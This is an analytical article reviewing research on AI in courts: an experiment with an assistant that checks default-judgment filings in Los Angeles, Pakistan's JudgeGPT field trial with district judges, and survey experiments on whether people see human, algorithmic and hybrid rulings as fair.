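| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 7% |
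| Sworn declaration about the records | 97% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 30% |
| Request no larger than the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements, which involved searching many pages for one fact. The time savings were small and not significant for the agreement to the debt, where students knew which document to look at, and for the sales of the debt, which took more reasoning.

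Students judged the size of requests about as accurately with the assistant as without it, but it may have helped them catch excessive requests. They rejected 61% of these without the assistant and 94% with it, while wrongly rejecting slightly more valid ones. Worledge and colleagues caution that the improvement comes from one or two cases.

Averaged over all seven requirements, students with the assistant were right 94% of the time. Approving everything would have been right just as often, but would have missed every defect. Most of the accuracy gain came from students rejecting fewer valid cases. For defects serious enough to prevent judgment, they accepted 91% of valid cases, up from 82%, but caught only nine of the 11 defective ones, up from eight.

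Students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the differences were not significant. In Green and Chen's experiments, people with the tool did clearly worse than the tool alone. One likely reason for the contrast is that a student can open the cited page and check a payment date, whereas nothing in a file confirms that a defendant's risk is 40%. The form of help also matters. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither reading time nor quality.

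The researchers also changed the defendants' names in 155 case files to suggest different races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This test did not examine how people used the assistant's advice.

### Counting over-reliance and useful reliance

Daish and colleagues measured automation bias by how often people agreed with the AI, but this counts agreement with correct advice as bias. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool for assessing prisoners' risk, only 3.2% of the time. Nobody recorded what the officials would have decided without the tool, so we can't tell from this figure whether they accept its assessments blindly.

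Worledge and colleagues instead used two counts, each comparing a student who had the assistant with another who reviewed the same case without it. Over-reliance is the number of cases in which the assistant was wrong and the aided student followed it, but the unaided student was right. Useful reliance, which they call appropriate reliance, is the number in which the assistant was right and the aided student agreed, but the unaided student was wrong.

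Suppose that pairs of students check one requirement in 100 cases, and the assistant is wrong in ten.

| Assistant | Unaided student | Cases | Aided student right | Aided student wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 78 | 76 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 10 (useful reliance) | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 7 | 4 | 3 (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The unaided students are right in 85 cases and the aided students in 91. Useful reliance adds ten correct answers and over-reliance removes three. The other rows add one and remove two, for a net gain of six.

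In the real study, users caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and useful reliance outweighed over-reliance. Over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement but appeared across the requirements.

These counts compare two different people, so they include ordinary disagreement. In the example, unaided students are right in seven of the ten cases where the assistant is wrong. If a second unaided student had a 70% chance of being right in each case, about two of the ten (10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1) would look like over-reliance even though neither student had seen any advice. Only about one of the three apparent cases of over-reliance would then be due to the assistant. Having two unaided students review each case would show how much to subtract. Recording the same person's answer before and after the advice avoids the problem, but committing to an answer first may make people more careful.

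People may also defer to advice from any source, not just AI. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalysed experiments in which mock jurors received conflicting sentencing recommendations from a judge and an AI. Whether a recommendation came from the judge or the AI had no significant effect on the sentences the jurors chose. An experiment that compares AI advice only with no advice can't separate trust in machines from a general willingness to take advice.

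### From ten minutes to four

The Los Angeles experiment was closer to court practice than its ten-minute limit suggests. The assistant saved students 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, on each requirement, which implies that they spent about 49 seconds on each without it and about 37 with it. For all seven requirements, that is 5.8 minutes and 4.3 minutes. If these timings include most of the reading, students without the assistant used little more than half of their ten minutes, and those with it worked at nearly the court's pace.

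With a strict four-minute limit, the unaided students would often have run out of time. They would probably have missed more defects, so the assistant might have improved accuracy by more than it did in the experiment. The measured time saving would have shrunk, because both groups would have worked up to the limit. But people in a hurry may also stop opening the citations, which would increase over-reliance.

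Unlike the students, court staff have often handled hundreds of cases and had feedback from judges, so they may gain less from the assistant or be better at noticing its mistakes. They also don't work from the students' checklist, so some of the benefit of introducing such a system could come from the checklist alone.

The biggest difference between the students and the Los Angeles court is the kind of mistake they make. Unaided students rejected many valid cases, and the assistant mainly helped them avoid this. The court almost never rejects a case. It had granted every audited case that the researchers sampled from requests, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The court needs help catching bad cases, but the evidence that the assistant helps catch serious defects is one extra catch in 11 reviews. The assistant will probably also save court staff time searching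 for facts, though perhaps not as much as it saved students. The students' 5.3-point gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how many wrongful judgments the court would avoid.

The students also used the assistant for only one session, and reliance can change with exposure. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes in its model that a judge follows advice more readily when a larger share of her cases come with it, but Virginia's judges became less responsive to their score over the years. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could show whether its staff keep checking the citations after the first few hundred cases.

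## The trial of a language model in Pakistan's courts

About half of Pakistan's trial judges have taken part in the first large field trial of a language model in working courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the country's judiciary and randomly chose which of 1,559 judges in 118 district courts would get it. Judges could use it on their own real cases. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending in 2024. The researchers therefore focused on whether the tool would help judges get through more work.

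### How JudgeGPT finds its sources

JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are now old. Judges who had tried ordinary chatbots on Pakistani law often got invented cases, so the researchers gave JudgeGPT a library of 943 statutes and 128,292 court opinions from 1900 to 2024. Most of the opinions came from a commercial database that judges already used for drafting.

The method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers first cut every document into overlapping passages of roughly two pages. When a judge asks, for example, whether a plaintiff has to appear in person to file a family suit, the software picks search terms from the question, ranks the passages by how well their words match, and adds the ten best to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages. Instructions hidden from the judge tell the model to cite only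 cases from the library.

A keyword search can miss a precedent that makes the same point in different words, and a footnote can cite a real case that doesn't support the claim. Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) notes that the researchers report no hallucination rate, so nobody outside the project knows how often the answers were wrong.

### Three groups from two lotteries

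| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Access only | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Both courses had six lectures, homework and a certificate. The JudgeGPT course took place on Zoom in the evenings and taught judges which tasks suited the tool and how to check its answers. Because the control judges also took a course, attending lectures can't by itself explain a difference between the two groups.

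The groups are so unequal because the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, wanted more of them to get the full package. How the groups were formed is a less visible problem. According to *Courts of Tomorrow*, a design document from October 2024, 979 judges volunteered at first. A lottery in February 2024 gave 487 of them the tool and the course immediately and made the other 492 wait until September. Meanwhile, 580 more judges had signed up, and a new lottery in October divided them into 218 trained judges, 180 with access only and 182 controls.

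Every control judge volunteered late, while 82% of the trained judges volunteered early. Before the trial began, the early volunteers used online legal resources more and were more confident in their legal research. Comparing all 1,197 trained judges with the 182 controls therefore mixes the effect of JudgeGPT with these differences. Only the 218 trained judges from the October lottery are a properly randomised match for the controls.

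### Use and attitudes

Trained judges logged in an average of 56 more times than control judges and sent 212 more prompts. Judges given access but no training logged in about 10 more times than control judges and sent 25 more prompts. These are intention-to-treat effects, so the averages include judges who never opened the tool.

The gap between 212 and 25 prompts overstates the course's effect on use, probably because most trained judges had access for longer. After 40 weeks of access, trained judges had sent just over 200 prompts each and the others fewer than 50. Some of the trained judges' prompts were also homework, since the JudgeGPT course set five assignments that required AI. Even so, the course clearly increased use, and judges who were given access without it used the model little.

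About 1,070 judges answered a survey roughly three months after their course. The table compares the published estimates with those from the October lottery alone. The last two rows use a scale from 1 to 4.

| Effect of JudgeGPT and its course | All trained judges | October lottery only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses AI at work at least once or twice a week | +13 points (margin 10) | +8 points (margin 13) |
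| Supports using AI in own work as a judge | +0.23 (margin 0.14) | +0.16 (margin 0.18) |
| Thinks an AI course can raise productivity | +0.15 (margin 0.12) | +0.07 (margin 0.16) |

All three effects shrink in the cleaner comparison, and none is clearly different from zero. Missing answers add to the uncertainty because, judging by the paper's balance table, 73% of the trained judges replied but only 58% of the controls did. When Mehmood and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the extra respondents were unusual, they found that the effect on frequent use could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points.

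In the survey, 55% of control judges, who had no access to JudgeGPT, said they used AI at work at least once or twice a week. *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2026) reports that lower courts were already using tools such as ChatGPT informally, including in a juvenile bail matter in 2023. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding a custom tool and a course where other chatbots are available. It can't show what would happen if judges who used no AI started using it.

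JudgeGPT's active users have since fallen from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 accounts. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that the gains in the trial are probably a lower bound, because newer models write better and invent less. That may be true for judges who keep using the tool, but a better model doesn't help those who have stopped. Virginia's judges also lost interest in their risk score after a couple of years.

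### What judges asked it to do

The researchers had the chat logs, which most studies of judges lack. A language model sorted the conversations by task, using only what the judges had typed. The table shows the average across 805 judges.

| Task | Share of a judge's conversations |
| --- | --- |
| General legal questions | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
| Drafting new text | 15% |
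| Finding cases or statutes | 12% |
| Advice on how to rule in a particular case | 8% |
| Summarising or questioning a document | 4% |
| Criticising an argument, translation, personal and other | 5% |

One judge described a quarrel between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should end. Another wanted to know whether to grant bail to a man accused of smuggling. (A third asked how to become Chief Justice, which counts as personal use.)

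Mehmood and colleagues also sorted the logs by how much of the thinking the judge had handed over. On average, 18% of a judge's conversations were what they call "substantive AI delegation", in which the judge asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. Judges held about 135,000 conversations up to May 2026, so if heavy users delegated as often as light ones, roughly 24,000 involved such delegation.

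The course moved judges towards editing and summarising and away from general legal questions, where invented answers are more likely. Telkom University reports that it also reduced the proportion of inappropriate delegation, but the number of such prompts can still rise if judges write more prompts overall. If inappropriate delegation fell from 25% of 25 prompts per judge to 18% of 212, the number would rise from about 6 to 38 per judge. A court that worries about delegation should measure both the proportion and the number.

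The logs also don't record what judges did with the answers. A judge who asks whether to grant bail may follow the reply or decide against it. Researchers could count over-reliance in the Los Angeles experiment, but they can't here because these cases have no known correct answers and no unaided judge to compare with.

### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases for each district, not for each judge, so the researchers could not simply compare trained judges' output with that of controls. They calculated the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and the course in the first round, in March 2024. Then they tested whether districts with a higher share had a bigger increase in resolved cases in 2024, compared with 2021 to 2023. This is a difference-in-differences design, like Albright's in Kentucky. The estimate was

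extra cases resolved in a year = 9,239 × share of judges trained

At the median share of 20%, that makes 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the 29,201 that an average district resolves. A typical district resolves far fewer than this average. The median across district-years is 11,731 cases, and 1,848 more would be a 16% increase.

Several results support the estimate. Districts with high and low shares looked similar beforehand, and their output had followed similar trends. The increase remained after leaving out any one region. Trained judges did not report working longer hours, so the extra cases apparently did not come from overtime.

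The number of judges a district had in the trial depended largely on how many volunteered, not on the lottery. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each, and 12 volunteer in one but only 2 in the other. If half the volunteers in each district win a place, 30% of the first district's judges are in the trial and 5% of the second's. If volunteers are concentrated in courts that are improving anyway, perhaps under an energetic senior judge, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT will include that improvement. The researchers could largely solve this by comparing districts that had similar shares of volunteers but different luck in the February lottery. Their published controls are the numbers of judges and vacant posts, which don't account for the share of judges who volunteered.

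Timing also makes the 2024 court figures harder to interpret. The 492 judges who had been told to wait got JudgeGPT in September 2024, but the calculation counts them as untreated even for the months when they had it. The general course for control judges did not begin until 2025, so any effect in the 2024 figures could come from the tool or from the attention and encouragement that came with a course.

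2024 was also an unusual year, with courts nationwide closing 5.0 million cases, 50% more than the 3.3 million closed in 2023. The method subtracts the average national change, but whatever caused the rise may have affected some districts much more than others.

Court output was not one of the trial's primary outcomes either. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Ash and Mehmood, 2024), which registered the trial that January, lists five: course attendance, use of the tool, the quality of judgments, and two kinds of opinion about AI. Case disposal was a secondary outcome, to be studied "if and when" the data became available. The registered analysis plan did not include it among the outcomes or describe the comparison between districts. The researchers had more freedom to choose how to measure exposure than a fixed plan would have allowed, though using data that arrive later is not improper.

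### Is 1,848 plausible?

The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with the usage records. An average district has 20 judges, so the estimate implies 9,239 / 20, or 462, extra cases a year for each trained judge. That is 38.5 a month on top of a normal 115, a gain of a third. For the 487 judges in the first round, the total is about 225,000 extra cases in 2024. Yet all JudgeGPT users held only about 60,000 conversations from March to December that year, some of them for homework. One conversation might produce a template for several similar orders, but nearly four extra resolved cases per conversation is hard to believe.

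The data may also contain an error. A share of judges can't exceed 1, but the paper's summary table lists this variable with a maximum of 48, an average of 1.68 and a standard deviation of 4.9. The text gives the standard deviation as 0.20.

The published margin of error, about 1,200 cases around the estimate of 9,239, suggests that the calculation used the version with a standard deviation of 4.9 rather than 0.20. With 118 districts, four years of data and a tenth of the variation in output left unexplained, a standard deviation of 4.9 should give a margin of about 700 cases. A standard deviation of 0.20 should give one of very roughly 18,000, and the estimate could not then be distinguished from zero. If the impossible values were used, a small number of districts could account for most of the result. The check that left out one region at a time is evidence against a single district being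 responsible, but not against several.

An alternative analysis in the paper uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share. It implies that doubling the number of trained judges would add about 15,000 cases a year to a district, though the result is only borderline significant. That is about eight times the 1,848 cases added in the main analysis when the share rises from 20% to 40%, which is too large a gap between two reasonable ways of estimating the same effect.

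David Autor, an economist at MIT who was not involved, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the 6.3% figure was credible. JudgeGPT may well have saved judges time, and a modest increase in output would not be surprising. But the evidence for this figure is weak until someone reruns the analysis with corrected shares and a control for volunteering.

The widely reported saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same estimate. Mehmood and colleagues calculated that 8 judges with JudgeGPT could do the work of 10 without it, then compared two judges' salaries with the cost of running the software. No court employed fewer judges, and the cost excludes the staff who built and maintained the tool. If the true gain per judge were 5% instead of 33%, the court would still need all 10 judges after rounding up, and the calculated saving would disappear.

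### Appeals

If judges were rushing, more of the losing parties might appeal. There were 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases on average, and the estimated change at median exposure is a fall of about 0.2, with a margin of error that just includes zero. This estimate uses the same measure of exposure as the one for resolved cases, so it has the same weaknesses.

Even a sound estimate would be weak evidence about the quality of rulings so soon. Someone who loses in November may not appeal until the following year, so a burst of closed cases can lower the appeal rate temporarily. Judges could also close more cases by taking the simple ones first, and fewer people would appeal those anyway. The appeals in these figures go to other judges within the district courts. Reversals by the High Courts would be better evidence of mistakes, but Mehmood and colleagues expect those to take several years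 to appear.

### The quality of written opinions

The researchers registered a plan to use a random sample of judgments from before and after the training, supplied by the Judicial Academy. Because Pakistan does not systematically digitise lower-court judgments, they instead used about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through their courses. A judge who has just finished a course on writing with AI may well submit the opinion she is proudest of, or one in which she used what she had learned.

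OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared opinions by the same judge from before and after the course, without being told which was which. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for controls. If quality had not changed, both figures would be about 50%, so nearly half of the 17-point difference comes from the controls' later opinions being rated worse, for no obvious reason. The analysis includes only 259 judges. A test designed for small samples in which group assignment only weakly predicts who used the tool gives p = 0.194, so the difference may be due to chance.

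Two Pakistani lawyers checked the grader on 90 pairs of opinions.

| Who compared the same opinions | Agreement on which was better |
| --- | --- |
| The two lawyers with each other | 73.0% |
| The lawyers with GPT-5-mini | 70.6% |
| GPT-5-mini with Google's Gemini | 70.0% |

These figures exclude ties, so guessing would give 50%. The model's choices matched the lawyers' almost as often as the lawyers' matched each other's, so it is a reasonable if rough substitute for a lawyer on ordinary pairs. But its errors could consistently favour the trained judges. Their opinions contained more AI-written text, by about 8.5 percentage points according to a detection program, and a language model may favour the style of another language model. The model disagreed with the lawyers in about 30 of every 100 pairs. If it chose the more AI-like opinion in most of those, that alone could produce a 17-point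 difference, even if the legal reasoning were no better. This is a plausible concern, because GPT-4.1's attempt at a Polish judgment also looked better than it was. The natural check would be to see which opinions the lawyers preferred in each group, but the paper doesn't report this.

The length and readability of the opinions hardly changed. The number of statutes and precedents cited may have fallen by about 3, from an average of 7. The estimate for trained judges is not statistically significant by itself, but a joint test of both groups with JudgeGPT rejects the hypothesis of no effect on citations (p = 0.037). Fewer citations could mean more concise writing or weaker reasoning, and someone would have to read the opinions to find out which.

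GPT-5-mini also scored opinions from 0 to 3 for language biased against women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. Neither score changed detectably. For gender, the control group averaged 0.26 and the margin of error on the effect was about 0.15, so the data do not rule out an increase of half. The paper also concludes that bias in "case outcomes" did not increase, but these scores measure only wording, and a ruling can be biased against women even when its language is neutral.

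### Who won?

The trial did not measure whether different people won their cases, whether more defendants got bail, or whether sentences changed in length. Ash and Mehmood had hoped to obtain win rates, conviction rates and case durations from the courts, but the 2026 paper reports none of them.

So the trial can't show whether JudgeGPT changes what judges decide, as the bail and sentencing studies did for risk scores. Suppose JudgeGPT's library contains many old opinions that favour landlords, and judges who consult it start to side with landlords in 60 of 100 eviction cases instead of 50. The published measures might not reveal this shift, because the courts could close just as many cases, tenants could be too poor to appeal, and the opinions could be better written than before.

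The 4,000 opinions could give a first indication of whether the training changed judges' decisions. Researchers could record who won each case, then compare the 218 trained judges in the October lottery with the 182 controls. The result would be tentative because judges chose which opinions to submit.

An earlier trial on court speed in Kenya avoided the problem of volunteers by assigning whole courts. According to the International Growth Centre's *Data science for justice* (2024), the treated courts received an official one-page summary of how many adjournments (postponements) they had granted. The summaries, which did not involve a language model, prevented an estimated 20,000 adjournments and made proceedings faster. A court that wants to clear its backlog might try such a summary first, or test it against a language model.

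The Pakistan trial appears to be the only field trial with published results on working judges' use of a language model. Brazil and India are already introducing such tools in their courts. The study planned in Los Angeles concerns court staff, not judges.

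## Measuring whether people trust AI-assisted rulings

Judges in the Pakistan trial gave their views on AI, but the trial's closest measure of litigants' views was the appeal rate. Most evidence on public trust comes from surveys in which people read about a fictional case and rate how it went. "Trust" can mean several things in these surveys.

Suppose the judge sees Pruitt's PSA scores and requires $2,000 that Pruitt doesn't have. Perceived fairness is whether he thinks the hearing was fair. Trust is whether he expects this court to treat other people well. Acceptance is whether he agrees that the judge had the right to make the ruling. Conduct is what he does, such as appealing or skipping his next hearing. These responses don't have to match. Pruitt might think the hearing was unfair but never appeal because he can't afford a lawyer, or think it was fair but appeal because his lawyer suggests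 it.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews evidence that litigants who think a procedure was fair are more likely to recognise the court's authority and accept its decision. That evidence comes from human courts, and it doesn't show how much people's behaviour changes when a fairness rating falls by half a point. Most of the experiments on AI measure only perceived fairness.

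### A sample vignette

Chen and colleagues gave each participant one short vignette about a 25-year-old named John Smith. In the bail version, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and a prosecutor charges him with intending to sell it. John, his family's only earner, asks for bail. The decision depends mainly on whether he is likely to flee or commit further offences, and bail is always denied. Three details of the vignette vary at random.

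| Detail | One version | The other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Very experienced judges | An algorithm that uses machine learning |
| Hearing | John presents his case in person (to a computer that transcribes his speech, if the algorithm decides) | The decision rests on the file alone |
| Interpretability | The reasoning follows a flowchart that anyone could check | The reasoning is too complex to describe in simple terms |

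Participants then rate how strongly they agree that the procedure was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also judge how thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John, and whether John felt he had a good chance to speak. They then estimate how often such decisions are correct, from 0 to 100.

The vignette describes the judges and the algorithm as equally good, able to predict John's conduct "to a very high degree of accuracy". Without that description, participants might have rated the algorithm lower only because they assumed it was less accurate.

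Each participant reads a single version, so the effect of the algorithm is the difference between two groups' average ratings. This makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers are looking for, but it also means that those who read about the algorithm have no judge to compare it with. Around a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether John had a hearing, so the measured effect of a hearing is probably smaller than its effect on careful readers.

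### The human-AI fairness gap

The human-AI fairness gap is how much less fair people rate a procedure when a machine decides instead of a human judge. In September 2020, Chen and colleagues presented the bail story and two others to 1,710 Americans and found a gap of 0.47 points (margin of error 0.19). They repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in March 2021 and found a gap of 0.58 points (margin of error 0.10).

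Average ratings in the second experiment were about 4.8 for the human judge and 4.2 for the algorithm. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, people were on average close to neutral about the algorithm. Individual answers varied by much more than the gap between the two averages. Judging by the published margin of error, if people from the two groups were paired at random, the one who read about the judge would give the higher rating in roughly 59% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

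A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points. The next table shows the results for each decision-maker in the second experiment.

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

People gave the algorithm credit for holding a hearing, which is surprising if they think that talking to a machine is pointless. But they gave the human judge at least as much credit, so the gap did not shrink. (It looks slightly larger with a hearing, though chance could explain that.)

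When Chen and colleagues say that these features can offset the gap, they mean that people rate an algorithm offering both a hearing and an interpretable decision about as highly as a human judge offering neither. Together, the two features add about 0.58 points, almost exactly the size of the gap. This comparison matters if a court now decides small claims on written submissions alone and could afford hearings only by automating them. It matters much less for bail in a place like Dane County, where a human already holds a hearing and replacing that person with an algorithm would lower perceived fairness whatever the algorithm offered.

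The case affected ratings more than the decision-maker did. The other two stories in the first experiment were an arbitration over a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens and the sentencing of a bank robber whose victim died of a heart attack.

| Story | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund for a camera | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

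People who read stories about a man named John thought it fairer for an algorithm to give him the maximum sentence than for a human to refuse him a refund. A fairness rating therefore means little without a comparison group that read the same story with a different decision-maker.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the gaps in the three stories, and suggest that people don't object more to a machine when the stakes are higher or the decision involves moral judgment. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap was 0.2 points larger for sentencing than for the refund, with a margin of error of about 0.45, so the true difference could be more than half a point.

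### Beliefs about accuracy

People may rate the algorithm as less fair because a machine can't listen or sympathise. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect comes from some other belief. For example, if the whole gap came from beliefs about accuracy, people who thought the judge and the algorithm equally accurate would rate them as equally fair.

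| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the gap it accounts for |
| --- | --- |
| How often it is correct | 29.3% |
| Whether it considered all the facts | 27.3% |
| Whether it understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Whether John felt he could voice his arguments | 2.0% |

On these figures, competence explains more of the gap than sympathy does, and about 30% of the gap is unexplained. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap may shrink or disappear in areas where courts can show that algorithms are more accurate.

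However, the analysis can't establish which belief came first. Participants rated fairness before they estimated accuracy, and someone who has just called a procedure unfair may then call it inaccurate too. The researchers adjusted for people's general trust in legal authorities, but they acknowledge that the analysis depends on a strong, untestable assumption. Participants had just read that the algorithm was highly accurate, but many evidently didn't believe it. People may also doubt an accuracy figure that a court publishes.

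Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied predictive policing, school admissions and the matching of refugees to places. They found that differences in perceived accuracy partly explained differences in perceived fairness, and that participants rated decisions made entirely by machine as the least fair. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), Henning and Langenbach tested three kinds of public decision with 4,250 participants and found that giving reasons makes decisions seem fairer. Giving reasons differs from what Chen and colleagues tested, because a court can give a defendant a reason ("you might flee") without showing how it weighed the facts. A published flowchart would let the defendant check the weighing.

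### A judge who reviews the recommendation

Courts that use algorithms tend to adopt a hybrid procedure, in which a human judge consults the algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final say. Few propose to let an algorithm decide alone. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested the hybrid procedure in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants read about either a human judge, an algorithm, or a judge who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

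In *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar abstract about the same research, Hermstrüwer (2026) adds that the human judge's review was either thorough or brief, both with the algorithm and without it. People again rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human court. The hybrid procedure closed this gap equally well whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

"Closed" means the researchers detected no remaining difference. If the five groups were equal in size and answers varied as much as in the 2022 study, an experiment of this size would probably detect a remaining gap of 0.2 points, about a third of the gap in the earlier bail experiment. So the hybrid procedure seems to remove most of the gap, although a small part could remain.

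Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found the same pattern in an online experiment where 264 people read a legal decision with different information about who had made it. Participants rated an AI judge lower on procedural fairness and on interactional fairness, meaning how respectfully and openly a decision-maker treats people. They rated the hybrid similarly to a human. But with about 88 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as large as the gap Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found, so it is weak evidence that people see hybrid and human judges as equally fair.

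### Approval for a review that does little

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues regard their result as a warning about what they call "human-washing". If people are satisfied as soon as a human is involved, however little the human does, a court can make a flawed system look legitimate by having a judge glance at its output.

Suppose an algorithm wrongly recommends jail for 10 of every 100 people. A judge who spends ten minutes on each file catches seven of these mistakes and wrongly jails three people, while a judge who spends thirty seconds catches one and wrongly jails nine. According to the experiments, the public would consider the two procedures equally fair, so a county that relied only on public opinion would have no reason to pay for the longer review.

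The participants' indifference may partly reflect the study's design. Someone who reads only about a brief review can't compare it with a thorough one, and might object if they saw both. But most real defendants are in the same position, because they see one hearing and have little idea how long the judge spent on the file.

There is also evidence that people do object when told plainly that the judge is not really deciding. For *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans online, half for a bail case and half for a sentencing case. The judge in every vignette was human and either relied fully on their own expertise, combined it with an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool.

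Participants picked words from a list to describe what they had read. Each positive word, such as "honesty", added a point and each negative word, such as "biased", took one away. They also answered questions about fairness and legitimacy on scales from 1 to 5.

| How the judge decided | Word score | Procedural justice | Legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own expertise only | 7.20 | 3.44 | 3.32 |
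| Expertise and AI | 5.59 | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| AI only | 1.41 | 3.21 | 3.14 |

A judge who relies fully on a tool does as little as one who briefly reviews its advice, or perhaps less. Yet a brief review did not lower ratings in one study, while full reliance got the lowest ratings in the other. The wording is the most likely reason, since "briefly reviews the recommendation" suggests that somebody checked it, while "relies fully on the AI" means that nobody did. If so, human-washing would stop working once a newspaper reported how seldom the judge disagrees with the software.

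Fine and colleagues also found that the combination of AI and expertise scored lower than expertise alone, which seems to contradict both hybrid studies. But the drop in procedural justice was only 0.09 points, and even an experiment with thousands of participants could fail to detect a drop that small.

The choice of measure matters as much as the vignette. Relative to the variation in individual answers, the difference between "expertise only" and "AI only" was nearly three times as large for the word score as for procedural justice, although the same people had read the same story. The procedural justice score averages four questions, three of which ask about judges in general, and reading about one judge may not change people's opinion of judges as a whole. If the story affected only the question about this particular judge, the answers to that question must have differed by about 0.9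 points to produce the 0.23-point difference in the table.

### Race and politics

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that the hybrid procedure closed the fairness gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. In a seminar abstract, Hermstrüwer describes the result differently, reporting that Black participants rated the hybrid court less fair than White participants did. In another seminar abstract, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Langenbach reports that the gap persisted among Black participants but was significantly smaller than among White participants.

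These three statements can all be true. For example, White participants might rate a human court 5.0, a hybrid court 5.0 and an algorithm 4.3, while Black participants rate them 4.8, 4.7 and 4.4. The gap between the human court and the algorithm is then smaller among Black participants (0.4 against 0.7), the hybrid court closes most but not all of their gap, and they rate the hybrid court lower than White participants do. Anyone who quotes a racial difference from this research should say which comparison they mean.

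Fine and colleagues report the opposite in their abstract, where they write that Black participants trusted decisions made with AI more, and saw them as fairer, than White and Hispanic participants did. But their averages for procedural justice, each based on about 100 people, don't support this.

| Participants | Case | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
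| Black | Bail | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Hispanic | Bail | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| White | Bail | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.15 |
| Black | Sentencing | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| Hispanic | Sentencing | 3.44 | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| White | Sentencing | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 |

Black participants gave higher ratings on average across all the vignettes, but this average includes their ratings of the judge who used no AI, whom they rated higher than any other group did. They rated the judge who combined AI with expertise no higher than White participants did. Adding AI to the judge's expertise lowered Black participants' ratings by 0.12 points for bail and 0.27 for sentencing. The corresponding drops among White participants were 0.00 and 0.04.

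Read this way, the two studies agree. A judge who uses AI loses almost no trust among White participants and some among Black participants. This agreement is tentative, because the comparison is one of many the table allows, and the overall test of whether race changed the effect of AI was not significant (p = 0.087). For sentencing, Black participants rated a judge who relied only on AI almost as highly as one who used none, and higher than one who combined AI with their own judgment. That may be chance, or it could mean that some people object less to the tool than to a judge who can choose when to follow it.

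In Fine and colleagues' experiment, Black participants gave the unassisted judge the highest ratings of any group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust of judges explains the racial difference. On that explanation, a judge's veto does little to reassure people who expect the judge to be biased. Some survey evidence does point to such distrust. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said the courts and police treat them less fairly than White people.

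### Believing that the judge trusts the tool

Fine and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI tools in the justice system and how much they thought judges did. Participants who thought judges trusted AI more tended to trust it more themselves. For each extra point of trust they attributed to judges, their own trust was higher by an average of 0.38 points among White participants and 0.65 points among Black participants.

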